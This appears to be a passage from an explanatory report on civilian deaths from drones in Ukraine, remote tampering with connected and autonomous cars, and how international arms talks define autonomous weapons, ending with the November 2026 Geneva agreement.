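| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 2,514 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 372 | 18% |

The UN counts only deaths and injuries it has verified, so the true numbers are higher. It has little access to Russian-occupied territory or Russia, and could not check most of what Russian authorities reported there.

People probably piloted most of these drones. The UN doesn't separate piloted drones from autonomous ones, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the arms talks in Geneva said drones able to strike independently had been used only in select instances. The activists want strict rules on autonomous weapons, so they had no obvious reason to understate how common these weapons are.

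The deaths show that a drone doesn't have to be autonomous to be very dangerous. EASA recorded only one death from civil drones in its member states in 2023 and 2024 together. Many of the drones in Ukraine are also small, and they differ from civil drones mainly in that they carry explosives and their users mean to kill.

In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. Human control did not protect these civilians, because a pilot who recognises a civilian through the camera can choose to attack rather than turn away. ISO 26262's controllability rating assumes that the people involved want to avoid harm, so it does not apply to a pilot who wants to cause it.

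Other weapons killed more civilians than short-range drones did in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177, and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed 92. On 2 November several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered for humanitarian aid. Ukrainian authorities put the deaths at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The UN was still verifying how many of the dead were civilians, but this attack alone may have killed more people than short-range drones did in all of October.

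These figures can't be used to test Russell's prediction, because they don't count autonomous drones separately. They suggest that a shortage of pilots limits armies less than it limits small groups. Deaths from short-range drones rose by 155% between 2024 and 2025 without widespread autonomy, in a war between states that can train thousands of pilots. A group of 20 people can pilot only about 20 drones at a time, so autonomy would increase the number it could use by a larger proportion than it would for an army, if the group could obtain the drones.

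### Connected cars and autonomous cars

An attacker might also take over somebody else's car through its outside connection, even if the car is not autonomous. In 2015 two security researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep, which had no self-driving software, while a journalist was driving it. The maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the problem. One of Schneier's readers cited the case and imagined the same happening to thousands of cars at once.

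| | No outside connection | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Human driver** | An outsider needs physical access | An outsider may be able to interfere remotely, as with the Jeep |
| **Software driver** | An outsider needs physical access | An outsider may be able to interfere remotely, with no driver to respond |

Connecting a car exposes it to remote tampering, whether a person or software is driving. An autonomous car that never connects to anything is safer from this kind of attack than a connected car with a human at the wheel.

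Autonomy still affects what happens after a break-in. A driver may notice that something is wrong and brake, if the brakes still respond. A driverless car's software already controls every movement, so an intruder who might reach it could gain more from it. Cars with driver assistance are in between, because their computers can steer and brake but a person is also watching the road.

Removing the connection wouldn't make an autonomous car safe from misuse, because its owner could still send it somewhere with a dangerous load. A connection gives malicious outsiders a way to attack the car, but it also lets a company record where its cars go and stop them if an owner misuses them, so designers have to weigh one danger against the other. Russell suggested to Crowder that drones could have similar safeguards, such as software that keeps them inside the country where they were sold. He expected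 some people to defeat the safeguards but thought they would still be useful.

### How arms talks define an autonomous weapon

Diplomats have mostly avoided the question of form by defining autonomous weapons by what they do. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2014) gives a typical definition in *Stopping killer robots*: a robotic weapon is autonomous if, once someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Russell's definition is narrower because it covers only attacks on people. Neither definition requires the weapon to fly, drive or be a particular size.

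Under Gubrud's definition, a vehicle can drive itself without being an autonomous weapon, and a weapon can be autonomous without moving at all.

| System | Moves without a human steering | Selects and attacks targets itself | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone with a remote pilot | No | No | No |
| Long-range drone sent to fixed coordinates | Yes, on a preset route | No | No |
| Driverless car sent with a bomb to a place a person chose | Yes | No | Probably not |
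| Drone that searches for people and attacks them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed gun that picks targets and fires | Does not move | Yes | Yes |

Lewis's driverless car bomb probably falls outside the definition, since a person chooses the target and the software only drives. So do most of the short-range drones in Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover neither, although other laws already prohibit terrorist bombings and attacks on civilians. The definition fits Russell's concern better, because weapons that choose their own targets don't each need a person to do it.

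Rules could still take a weapon's physical form into account. Russell told Crowder that a treaty might ban only weapons that target people, and allow autonomy in submarines or air combat, where he saw less danger of mass killing. Such rules would depend on both a weapon's function and a judgment about how many people it could reach.

Countries discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules and had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Around 100 countries supported legally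 binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The agreement doesn't yet prohibit any weapon. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".
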